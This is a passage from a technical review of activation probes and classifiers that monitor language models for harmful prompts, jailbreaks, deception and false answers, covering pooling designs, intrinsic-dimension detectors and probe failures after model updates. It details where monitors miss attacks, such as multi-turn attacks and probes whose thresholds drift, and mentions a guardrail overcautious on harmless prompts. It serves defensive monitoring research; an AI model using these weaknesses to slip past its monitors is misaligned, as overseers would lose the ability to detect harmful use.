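Taking the maximum token score makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because the probe has more chances to make a mistake. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, the probe raises a false alarm on 0.1% of 1,000-token prompts and 59% of 900,000-token prompts.

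The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests computes an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 consecutive tokens and takes the highest result. The attack fills a large share of at least one window, however long the prompt is, and a single odd token has less influence than it would under a plain maximum.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
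|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| MultiMax with 20 weight vectors | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% |
| Highest 10-token window (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |

The selected probe handles long prompts almost as well as the attention probe trained on them, and it takes less compute to train. The 20-vector MultiMax probe catches every long attack but also flags most harmless long prompts, so it would be unusable on its own.

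Better pooling can't help if the token scores don't distinguish attacks from legitimate security work. Kramár and colleagues therefore included harmless questions about past security incidents, requests to check code for vulnerabilities, and ordinary user traffic in the training data. They also added conversations that gradually become malicious and similar ones that stay harmless. They conclude that good generalisation needs both suitable pooling and varied data. The table supports the claim about pooling better than the claim about data, because it mostly compares designs trained on the same data. The selected probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, even though the training set included some.

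Sending uncertain cases to a language model can catch some of the remaining errors. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash for the 8% of prompts that the selected probe classified with the least confidence gave a lower error rate than using the probe or Gemini alone, although these estimates were very uncertain. None of these methods makes probes reliably robust to deliberate evasion.

### Geometry or narrow data?

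Narrow training data explains more of these failures than geometry does. Jayabahu and Ying and colleagues trained new linear probes on broader data without changing the models, and the probes worked. Yoo and Skapars also kept the training examples the same and changed only which components the probe could use. None of these changes would have helped if uneven variance had made deception unreadable.

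Geometry does affect how badly a probe fails. A shortcut that separates the training classes more clearly gets more weight, so its reversal does more damage. If the class means in the two-feature example had been (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), the trained probe would have been (1, 0.5), and its AUROC after the styles swapped would have been 0.83 instead of 0.03. Penalties on large weights favour high-variance directions, so they make the failure worse when a shortcut lies along one. The failure on long prompts is a separate problem, because a probe with the right direction can still miss an attack if it averages over too many tokens.

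The evidence for varied training data is also limited, because most of the successful repairs used labelled examples from the setting where the original probe had failed, or from similar settings. A developer who doesn't know which of a probe's learned shortcuts will fail on new data can't be sure that a larger dataset will remove it. Developers can at least estimate the risk by excluding all examples of one type of deception, style or prompt length from training at a time, then testing on the excluded examples with the layer and threshold fixed in advance.

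Comparing a probe with methods that use only the text can help show what the probe relies on. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained monitors to predict whether a user's hint or an injected instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used the model's internal state from the original conversation, while others used its state after it processed a paraphrased or reformatted copy, or the same text under a different system prompt. The original state improved the AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative, so most of the useful signal could be recovered from the conversation's text. If a deception probe and a text classifier trained on the same examples both fail under the same change of style, the probe is probably relying on wording too, and the training examples are the first thing to fix.

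## Detecting harmful prompts and false answers from intrinsic dimension

The probes described so far score a text by where its hidden states lie along a chosen direction. Other detectors estimate the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states, using only the distances between them. These detectors have separated malicious from ordinary prompts with about 90% accuracy. But measures of the model's uncertainty usually do as well or better, and the published comparisons don't show that adding intrinsic dimension improves them.

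### From one prompt to a list of dimensions

Most of the estimates discussed earlier came from thousands of prompts, with one vector from each. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, instead estimate a separate dimension for every prompt, using the hidden states of all its tokens. For a 600-token prompt in Llama 3 8B, the detector works like this:

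1. Run the prompt through the model and save the 600 hidden states at each of the 32 layers.
2. At each layer, compare every token's distances to its second and fourth nearest neighbours within the prompt, and use Gride to turn the ratios into one dimension.
3. List the 32 estimates in order. This list is the prompt's dimension profile.
4. Give the profile to a logistic regression, which has learned a weight for each layer from labelled prompts.

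The detector can block a prompt before the model generates any text. But it needs long prompts, because estimates from fewer tokens have more random error. For independent points, the random error of a nearest-neighbour estimate such as TwoNN is about 4% with 600 tokens and 10% with 100.

The estimates are around 10, compared with around 40 when only the last token of each prompt is used. As in the earlier studies, they peak in the early to middle layers. Viswanathan and colleagues found that shuffling a prompt's tokens raised the dimension within the prompt, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that shuffling lowered the dimension of last-token states. The peak in Viswanathan and colleagues' estimates was higher when they cut the text into smaller pieces before shuffling it.

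They attribute the difference to shared meaning. The tokens of a coherent passage concern the same subject, so their hidden states vary in fewer ways, and shuffling the tokens disrupts this shared meaning. Shuffling keeps the same tokens, so vocabulary can't explain the rise in dimension. In a second test, they replaced words in Wikipedia passages with random ones. Replacing 10% of the words raised the average dimension, and the increase levelled off when around 40% to 60% were replaced.

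### Dimension and surprisal

Shuffled text is also harder to predict. A token's surprisal is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so less likely tokens have higher surprisal. Viswanathan and colleagues compared average surprisal with dimension for 2,244 passages, each cut to 1,024 tokens, from the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources. In Llama 3, Mistral, Pythia and OPT, passages with higher surprisal had higher dimensions, even in early layers. For OPT, the rank correlation was 0.69 or 0.73, depending on which neighbours they used to estimate dimension.

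To explain the link, they consider a model whose next-token probabilities are equally likely to be any distribution over D tokens. The expected entropy is then

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D

which is 1.93 for 10 tokens and 2.60 for 20. Entropy therefore grows with the number of directions in which the predictions can vary.

This doesn't establish a general law, because multiplying all the logits by 10 would make the predictions much more confident without changing the ratios between distances, which determine the estimated dimension. In Llama, the correlation between the dimension of the logits and the average entropy was 0.6, too weak for one to substitute for the other.

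### The malicious-prompt test

Viswanathan and colleagues tested the detector on three public collections, which they call MALICIOUS, JAILBREAK and ATTACK. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. They kept prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens, used 3,000 malicious and 3,000 benign ones for each test, and trained the detector on 80% of them.

They compared the dimension profile with two language models that developers use to screen for unsafe content, Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard 3. They also built an entropy profile using the Tuned Lens, a set of trained linear maps that turn each layer's hidden states into next-token predictions. They averaged the entropy of those predictions over the prompt. The table gives accuracies, where guessing would score 0.50.

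| Detector | ATTACK | JAILBREAK | MALICIOUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension profile | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Entropy profile | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

The profile classifiers learned from 4,800 labelled prompts from the same collection as the test prompts, while the two screening models applied their own general safety policies. This difference makes the classifiers' large lead less impressive.

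Dimension beat entropy only on JAILBREAK, and the table may have those two scores swapped. When the researchers repeated the test on shorter prompts, entropy scored 0.88 to 0.98 on JAILBREAK and dimension only 0.59 to 0.68, which would agree with the table if its two entries were switched. The 500–600-token results for the other two datasets also look swapped, because dimension jumps to 0.97 on both while entropy drops. If the JAILBREAK scores are swapped, entropy was more accurate on all three datasets.

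Entropy scored higher than intrinsic dimension in all 12 comparisons on prompts of 100 to 500 tokens. At 100 to 200 tokens, for example, dimension scored 0.79, 0.60 and 0.89 on the three datasets, and entropy scored 0.97, 0.94 and 0.96.

The researchers describe intrinsic dimension and Tuned Lens entropy as complementary signals. Their correlation of about −0.5 around layer 20 of Llama gives this some support, since it suggests that the two overlap only partly. But the researchers didn't train a classifier on both profiles together, which would have tested whether adding dimension improves on entropy alone.

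### False answers and machine-written text

In *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024) tried to identify false answers from Llama 2 by estimating an intrinsic dimension for each answer. They took the hidden state of the answer's last token in a middle layer, measured its distances to the states of other answers, and applied the maximum-likelihood estimator to those distances. False answers tended to have higher dimensions. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, they averaged 12.0, compared with 8.7 for correct answers.

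The table shows AUROCs averaged over four question-answering datasets, with no worked examples in the prompts. Semantic entropy samples ten answers to a question and measures how much their meanings differ. SAPLMA is a classifier trained on hidden states, and P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
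| P(True) | 0.540 | 0.576 |
| SAPLMA | 0.614 | 0.618 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.694 | 0.736 |
| Local dimension | 0.737 | 0.751 |
| Local dimension, corrected for uneven density | 0.746 | 0.764 |

The correctness labels are a weakness. Yin and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, was at least 0.5. If the reference is "James Coburn", the reply "James Coburn played the title role in the Flint films" scores only 0.33 on the usual version of ROUGE-L, so a correct answer counts as false because it is long. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that overlap labels inflate the scores of hallucination detectors, and that answer length alone can match complex detection methods. Yin and colleagues report similar results with other labelling rules, but they don't compare their method with one that uses only answer length.

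In *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (2023), Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues used dimension to distinguish human from machine writing. They connected the points in a text's cloud with the shortest possible network of lines, as Mordacq and colleagues did for the helix, then raised each line's length to a power α and added the results. The dimension is the value of α at which this sum stops growing as points are added. For a surface, that value is 2, because four times as many points make the lines about half as long, so the sum of their squared lengths stays roughly constant. This measure detected machine-written text slightly better on average than their baseline, the maximum-likelihood estimator.

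Human text had the higher dimension in this test, whereas in Yin and colleagues' study human answers had lower dimensions than false model answers. The results are compatible because the first describes the spread of tokens within a text and the second describes the position of one answer among many, so "higher dimension" doesn't mean the same thing in every detector. Surprisal might explain why human text had the higher dimension here, since machine-written text tends to be more predictable.

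### Tests on newer models

Research from 2026 tests related ideas on newer models but doesn't repeat the malicious-prompt experiment. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) use intrinsic dimension only to choose a layer, then train a small neural network on that layer's hidden states to detect false answers. The layer with the highest dimension is often a poor choice, because many models have a second, higher peak near the output. Their rule takes the first peak that isn't soon followed by a sustained rise. They report that it consistently finds one of the best layers and that the resulting detector beats existing methods. Osman and colleagues argue that some late peaks are sampling artefacts, which is another reason to ignore them.

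Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result for intrinsic dimension in *Isotropy Cliffs*. They gave five models, including Qwen3-8B, multiple-choice questions and measured how the geometry of last-token states changed between two neighbouring layers. Across tasks and prompt formats, the change in dimension was unrelated to accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.03), while larger drops in isotropy went with higher accuracy (−0.84). But they chose the two layers partly because isotropy dropped sharply there, which favours isotropy in the comparison. The result concerns accuracy on whole sets of questions, so it doesn't rule out using dimension to detect individual false answers.

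### The alternative: a classifier on the hidden states

A detector can also learn directly from hidden states, without estimating their dimension. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) built such a guardrail for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The guardrail is a six-layer neural network, although the paper's title might suggest a linear probe. It uses the final-layer hidden state from just before the model starts its answer to sort prompts into four classes, according to whether they are harmful and whether they use a jailbreak-style framing.

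On WildJailbreak, a dataset with all four classes, the guardrail had an accuracy of 94% and an AUROC of 0.981 for harmful against benign prompts. Its average F1 score over the four classes, which weights rare and common classes equally, was lower at 0.877. The guardrail probably does worst on harmless prompts with a jailbreak framing, since Saglam and colleagues report that it is overcautious with these.

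The guardrail blocked more harmful prompts than Llama Guard 3, with 13.9 million parameters compared with Llama Guard 3's 8 billion. Adding it to Llama more than halved the number of harmful responses. Like the dimension detector, it had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of data as most of its test prompts. All its training data came from one dataset.

The 94% that Saglam and colleagues got from a hidden-state classifier can't be compared with the 90% to 94% that Viswanathan and colleagues got from dimension profiles, because the two studies used different prompts and classes. Neither study tested both methods. For now, the hidden-state classifier is the better default because it needs only one vector, not hundreds of tokens. A dimension profile could add information, since it measures the spread of all the tokens, while the classifier uses only the last one.

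### Length, neighbours, topic and surprisal

Prompt length affects dimension estimates, so a difference in length between malicious and benign prompts could help a detector. Viswanathan and colleagues partly controlled for this by testing prompts in 100-token ranges. A detector using dimension still scored at least 0.79 on MALICIOUS and 0.88 on ATTACK, which suggests that length isn't the main explanation on these datasets. They don't say whether each range had equal numbers of malicious and benign prompts. If 85% of the prompts in a range were malicious, a detector that always answered "malicious" would score 0.85.

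The number of neighbours matters less for these conclusions. The link with surprisal held for three choices of neighbours and two other estimators, although it was weaker with the closest neighbours. The researchers also checked Gride's assumptions by plotting the distance ratios for one prompt. The plot for the first and second neighbours was a straight line, as expected. The plot for the second and fourth was a curve, which is no cause for concern because Gride's formula predicts one.

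Topic and formatting are harder to rule out. The benign half of ATTACK came from the Pile, so a classifier could do well by distinguishing instructions to a chatbot from articles and code. Repetition could matter too, because Osman and colleagues showed that the estimate measures something different when a word's nearest neighbours are copies of the same word. A jailbreak template that repeats its instructions might stand out for that reason alone. The classifiers transferred between the three collections, most reliably when trained on MALICIOUS or ATTACK, but the collections may share the same formatting differences between harmful and benign prompts.

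How well an entropy score detects harmful prompts can depend heavily on the benign prompts used for comparison. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) tested entropy scores on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 7B. Average entropy at one layer gave inconsistent results, with AUROCs of 0.67, 0.89 and 0.62. The share of token-to-token steps at which entropy fell (or rose, for Gemma) worked better against ordinary benign prompts, with an average AUROC of 0.94 for Llama and Qwen3 and 0.76 for Gemma. Against harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, its AUROC dropped to 0.35, 0.35 and 0.44, meaning it usually ranked the harmless prompts as more suspicious. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score reflects how a prompt is put together, not whether it is harmful. They left comparisons with length, topic and hidden-state baselines to future work.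 Because intrinsic dimension is related to entropy, detectors based on it also need testing on lookalike prompts.

None of these studies held surprisal fixed while testing dimension, so dimension's separate value for safety screening is unproven. A direct test would match malicious and benign prompts on length, topic, format and average surprisal, then train one classifier on the entropy profile and hidden states and a second on those features plus the dimension profile. If the second classifier did better on prompts from a new source, that would show that the dimension profile adds useful information beyond the other features.

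### Why an inaccurate dimension can still work

A detector's score has to differ between the two classes, but it doesn't have to estimate the dimension correctly. If an estimator returned 15 for every true value of 20 and 20 for every true value of 40, it would rank the texts in the same order as the true values would, so the AUROC wouldn't change.

Yin and colleagues' dimension estimates ranged from about 6 to 30 depending on the number of neighbours, and detection worked best when the neighbours included nearly the whole dataset. At that scale the estimate is no longer local and may mostly measure how unusual an answer is. Suppose the other answers lie at distances 1, 1.5 and 2 from one answer, and at 11, 11.5 and 12 from another. The maximum-likelihood estimate is about 2 for the first and 15 for the second, because the second answer is so far from the others that its distances are nearly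 equal in proportion. If false answers tend to be outliers, they will get high estimates whatever the true dimension is. The average distance to the other answers would then be a simpler detector, but Yin and colleagues didn't include it as a baseline.

The scale of a score like this depends on the data. With the corrected estimator, correct answers on CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions, averaged 14.0, higher than the 12.0 for false answers on TriviaQA. A threshold set on TriviaQA would therefore flag many correct CoQA answers. Language also shifts the measure used to detect machine-written text. *Counter Turing Test (CT^2)* (2024) reports values of 6 to 7 for Hindi, compared with about 9 for most European languages, so a threshold set on European text could mistake human Hindi for machine writing. Developers who use dimension as a warning score would need to keep the estimator,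 the neighbours and the reference texts constant, then set a separate threshold for each kind of text.

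## Safety classifiers after the underlying model changes

Engineers train a safety classifier on the hidden states of one version of a model. When the developer fine-tunes or replaces that model, the same prompt produces different hidden states, but the classifier keeps its old weights and threshold. Tests on released models suggest that the classifier often still ranks prompts well, but its threshold flags far more or far fewer of them than intended.

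### Why a fixed boundary can stop fitting

Rotating two vectors together leaves their dot product unchanged. For example, (3, 4) and (1, 1) have a dot product of 7, and so do (−4, 3) and (−1, 1), the same vectors rotated by 90 degrees. Rotation also preserves lengths, so a developer could merge the learned RMSNorm weights of a Llama-style model into the matrices that follow, rotate every hidden state, adjust the weights to match, and get exactly the same outputs. A probe trained before the rotation would still use the old direction.

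Suppose the hidden states of harmful prompts average (1, 0), those of harmless prompts average (−1, 0), and the probe uses the first coordinate as its score. The table gives the probe's AUROC after all the hidden states rotate, assuming each class is normally distributed. In the middle column, both coordinates have a variance of 1 within each class before the rotation. In the last column, the second coordinate has a variance of 100 instead.

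| Rotation | Equal variance | Uneven variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 10° | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 30° | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With equal variances, a 30-degree rotation shrinks the gap between the average scores by only 13%. With uneven variances, even a 10-degree rotation adds enough noise from the second coordinate to quadruple the score's variance. A probe retrained on the rotated states would score 0.92 in every row, because rotation preserves the information.

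### A simulated collapse

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) reported in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* that a tiny change in embeddings can make a toxicity classifier useless. They embedded 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, using the last token's hidden state in two Qwen models. One was a 0.6-billion-parameter base model, trained only to predict text, and the other was a 4-billion-parameter model tuned to follow instructions. They scaled every embedding to length 1 and trained a logistic regression on standardised coordinates. To imitate a model update, they altered the test embeddings by an amount σ without changing the classifier.

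The classifier's AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50 once σ passed 0.02. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8, so a team that monitored confidence could miss the failure. The paper's other figures imply that about 80% of errors were confident, not 72%, because accuracy was 51.7% and 38.4% of all examples were confident but wrong.

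The abstract equates a σ of 0.02 with a rotation of about 1 degree. But the appendix defines three kinds of drift, and the same σ means something different in each.

| Drift | Change to each embedding | Angle at σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Add independent noise with standard deviation σ to each of 896 coordinates | 31° |
| Directional | Add the same vector of length σ to every embedding | 1.1° |
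| Subspace | Mix in a randomly rotated copy of the embedding | 1.8° |

Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 per coordinate has a total length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.60. It is nearly perpendicular to the embedding, which has length 1, so adding it rotates the embedding by about 31 degrees, a large change. If the embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.8, for example, a typical coordinate would vary between texts with a standard deviation of only 0.015. This is less than the noise, so a classifier could easily fall to chance accuracy.

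Directional drift matches the abstract's 1 degree but shouldn't cause a collapse. It adds the same amount to every score, apart from a tiny effect of rescaling to length 1, so the ranking of the comments should barely change. But Sahoo and colleagues report that all three kinds of drift lowered AUROC to between 0.46 and 0.52 at their largest setting. The published formula for directional drift doesn't explain its drop, and the paper doesn't specify which kind of drift produced the headline figure, so the claim that 1 degree is enough to cause a collapse is unsupported.

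The appendix's explanation for the sudden failure leaves out standardisation, which divides each coordinate by its small standard deviation and so magnifies the noise. The appendix calculates a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79 at σ = 0.02 and treats this as the point where classification breaks down. At that ratio, however, the score is 1.67 times the noise's standard deviation, so the noise would flip a typical prediction only 5% of the time.

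Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that alignment training makes toxic and harmless text harder to separate, because the Fisher ratio, a measure of separation, was 4.23 for the base model and 3.12 for the instruction-tuned one. The models differ almost sevenfold in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. The researchers acknowledge that their simulated drift may not resemble real updates, and they list the size of real drift as an open question.

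### What happens on real successors

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) compared four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with two successors of each, a chat model from the same developer and a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 samples curated with its R1 model. Tsatsos trained probes to separate safe from unsafe prompts in the base models, then applied them unchanged to the successors.

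The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from other sources, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. These results resemble the equal-variance column of the earlier table more than the uneven one. For the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the available class separation, slightly more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles alone. Part of the rotation may therefore have been in directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

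Tsatsos divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model before measuring angles. Without this step, a few outlier dimensions dominated the result, and the cosine for one pair of models ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the prompts. In an earlier run, the hidden states of the reasoning models had average cosines of 0.79 to 0.96 with those of their base models. For models trained further with reinforcement learning alone, the cosines stayed above 0.999, so the hidden states had barely changed direction.

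Probes trained on the chat models themselves separated the classes better than the base models' own probes did, by 0.016 to 0.052 in AUROC. This is better evidence about the effect of alignment training than Sahoo and colleagues' comparison, which suggested the opposite, because each chat model was the same size as its base model.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that fine-tuning damaged probes more than quantisation did. Duan trained probes on two chat models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and refusals, then tested them after 12 kinds of update. Quantisation was mostly harmless, with at most 3.3% of probes losing 0.05 or more of AUROC. That share rose to 43% after LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding a small low-rank update to its weight matrices, and to 54% after LoRA on a quantised model. Retraining the probes recovered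 a median of 98% of the loss, so most of the information was still present but encoded differently.

Probes for personal data were the most fragile. Duan suggests that this information lies in low-variance directions, which fine-tuning could displace more easily, but didn't test this. Some of the fine-tuning also taught the models to remove personal data, which alone could explain the result.

Duan's results conflict with Tsatsos's less than they might seem to. Duan's probes read only the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, just before the model responds, while Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens. The tasks and fine-tuning data also differed. The choice of layer is a less likely explanation for the different results. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, averaged over all tokens and tested every second layer, mostly on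 base models and their chat versions. Only 2 of 156 probes lost 0.05 AUROC or fell below 0.70.

### Good ranking with the wrong threshold

A classifier can stop working as deployed even if its AUROC stays stable. Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts and kept it fixed after the update. The table shows four of their 18 main comparisons.

| Update | AUROC | Benign prompts flagged, relative to before | Harmful prompts caught |
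|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 0.917 → 0.911 | 17.4 times | 40% → 79% |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.978 → 0.973 | 0.06 times | 74% → 37% |
| Llama 3 8B chat to Llama 3.1 | 0.981 → 0.981 | 2.3 times | 77% → 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 0.909 → 0.913 | 1.6 times | 37% → 43% |

The share of benign prompts that the probe flagged at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons. Eight of these involved training a base model for chat, and the other two were updates from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. The update to Mistral's chat model was the most dangerous, because the probe missed far more harmful prompts while AUROC changed little.

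The scores of benign prompts explain most of these changes. If they follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, the share above a threshold T is

1 − Φ((T − μ)/s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With μ = 0 and s = 1, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign prompts. If an update adds 1 to every score, which doesn't affect AUROC, the probe flags 9% of them.

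This formula also gives developers a check that needs no labelled harmful prompts. They run stored benign prompts through the new model, calculate μ and s, and compare the predicted share with the old one. In Shire and Kim's tests on base models and their successors, the check caught 92% of the cases in which the share had at least doubled or halved, while a check based on AUROC caught 2%. Shire and Kim's check also cleared 90% of the other cases.

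Recalculating the threshold from 1,000 stored benign prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target on average, but it can't improve how the probe ranks prompts. The Mistral probe caught 79% of harmful prompts partly because it also flagged 15% of benign ones, so restoring the 1% false-alarm rate would lose much of that gain in detection.

### Reusing sparse autoencoders

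Sparse autoencoders often transfer from base models to chat models too. Tsatsos describes work by Kissane and colleagues in which an autoencoder trained on base Mistral 7B preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model. The same approach reconstructed hidden states poorly in the first Gemma 2B model. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which released autoencoders for Gemma 2, found that those trained on the 9B base model worked almost as well on its chat version.

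A feature's meaning may change even when reconstruction is good. Tsatsos also reports that Galichin and colleagues found that features from base models stayed relevant in chat models but activated in different patterns. Researchers who use a feature as a warning signal should therefore recheck which texts activate it.

### Shared geometry within model families

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) asked whether models of different sizes arrange their vocabulary in the same way. They took the same 20,000 tokens from each model in a family, calculated the cosine between every pair, and correlated the results across models. Because this method compares only cosines, it works even when the models' vectors have different lengths.

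The correlations were high for most models in the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families but low for Gemma 2. In the larger Llama 3 models, which keep separate tables for input and output, the unembeddings matched those of other models but the input embeddings didn't. The correlation between Llama 3 base models and their chat versions was always close to 1.

A correlation of 1 between two models' cosines doesn't mean a classifier will transfer, because rotating one model's vectors changes their directions but not the cosines between them. To reuse a direction, researchers also have to find the rotation, or some other map between the two spaces. Lee, Weber and colleagues used least squares on 100,000 shared tokens to fit a matrix that maps one model's unembeddings to another's. They then multiplied a steering vector from the first model by this matrix, scaled the result, and added it to the second model's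 hidden states.

Steering vectors from the 1B and 3B Llama 3 models mostly affected the 8B model in similar ways to its own vectors, across behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal. Vectors for reducing toxicity also transferred between GPT-2 models. These experiments tested whether a vector keeps its effect in another model, not how reliably it steers in the first place.

The method fits the map to unembeddings but applies it to displacements between hidden states, which relies on the unstated assumption that the same map suits both. If the second model's hidden states were twice as large in one coordinate and its unembeddings half as large, the fitted map would halve that coordinate of the steering vector instead of doubling it. A rotation changes both kinds of vector in the same way, so the method should work best when the two models' spaces differ mainly by a rotation.

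### Mapping new hidden states back to old ones

For a safety probe, engineers can fit the map directly to hidden states. They run the same prompts through the old and new models and save the states at the same layer and token positions. If x_i is the old state for prompt i and y_i is the new one, they choose the matrix A that minimises

Σ |x_i − A y_i|² + λ|A|²

The second term, a ridge penalty, discourages large entries in A. The old probe w then scores a new state y as w · (Ay). If an update rotated every state by 90 degrees, the old states (1, 0) and (0, 1) would become (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Those two pairs would be enough to find the map that reverses the rotation.

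The prompts need no labels, but their embeddings must vary in the relevant directions. With only the first of those two pairs, A could send (−1, 0) anywhere. With 4,096 coordinates, A has 16.8 million entries, and fitting it without a penalty takes at least 4,096 independent pairs. Like a sparse autoencoder, the map is fitted to minimise squared error, so it may be least accurate in the low-variance directions where some concepts lie. Engineers can instead use a Procrustes map, which restricts A to rotations and reflections. It has fewer numbers to estimate but can't undo stretching.

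Duan fitted such maps for 216 combinations of model, probe, update and layer, 111 of which needed repair. The maps repaired all 111, with repair defined as recovering at least half of the lost AUROC. Typical results were much better than this minimum. For example, probes for harmful requests returned to an AUROC between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951 before the updates. Randomly pairing the old and new states made performance worse, so the repair depended on real correspondences between prompts.

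The threshold still has to be reset after the states are mapped. In Shire and Kim's tests, the ridge map left the false-alarm rate too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 comparisons, and the Procrustes map did so in 13 of them. A likely reason the ridge map failed is that least-squares predictions vary less than the values they predict, which changes the spread of the scores.

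A map between the two models' embeddings cannot restore a distinction that the new model has lost. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* examines guard models, including Llama Guard and Granite Guardian. Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to 0% after it was fine-tuned on entirely benign data. According to the paper, this happened because fine-tuning destroyed the boundary between harmful and benign content inside the model.

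### Checks to run at each update

Before an update, engineers should save a set of benign prompts, including some that merely sound harmful, and a labelled set of harmful ones. They should also save the old model's hidden states for both sets, or keep the old model available. Afterwards, they can run the same prompts through the new model and check the following:

1. **Input format.** The chat template, layer and token positions should match those the probe was trained on. If the template has to change, its effect is part of the update.
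2. **False alarms.** Count the benign prompts above the old threshold. At a 1% rate, 1,000 prompts give about 10 flags, with a standard deviation of about 3, so detecting a small change takes a larger set.
3. **Missed attacks.** Measure the share of harmful prompts caught at the old threshold, separately for each type of harm. An average can hide a large drop in one type.
4. **Ranking.** Calculate AUROC on the labelled prompts. If it has held up, recalculate the threshold from the benign prompts and repeat the third check.
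5. **Remaining signal.** If AUROC has fallen, train a new probe on the new hidden states. If that works, the information has moved, and engineers can deploy the new probe or fit a map. If it fails, they should try other layers or another kind of detector.

Engineers can often retrain a classifier for a new model using the old labels, so they only have to extract new hidden states. The labels remain valid because whether a prompt asks for help with an attack doesn't depend on the model. A map between the two models' hidden states is more useful when the original training data are no longer available. Probes for deception are harder to update because their labels may describe answers that the new model wouldn't give.

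Another option is to classify prompts using embeddings from a separate model, as *Reflex-Guard* does with BGE. Updating the main model then doesn't change the classifier's inputs, as long as the embedding model stays the same. But the classifier can't use anything the main model computes.
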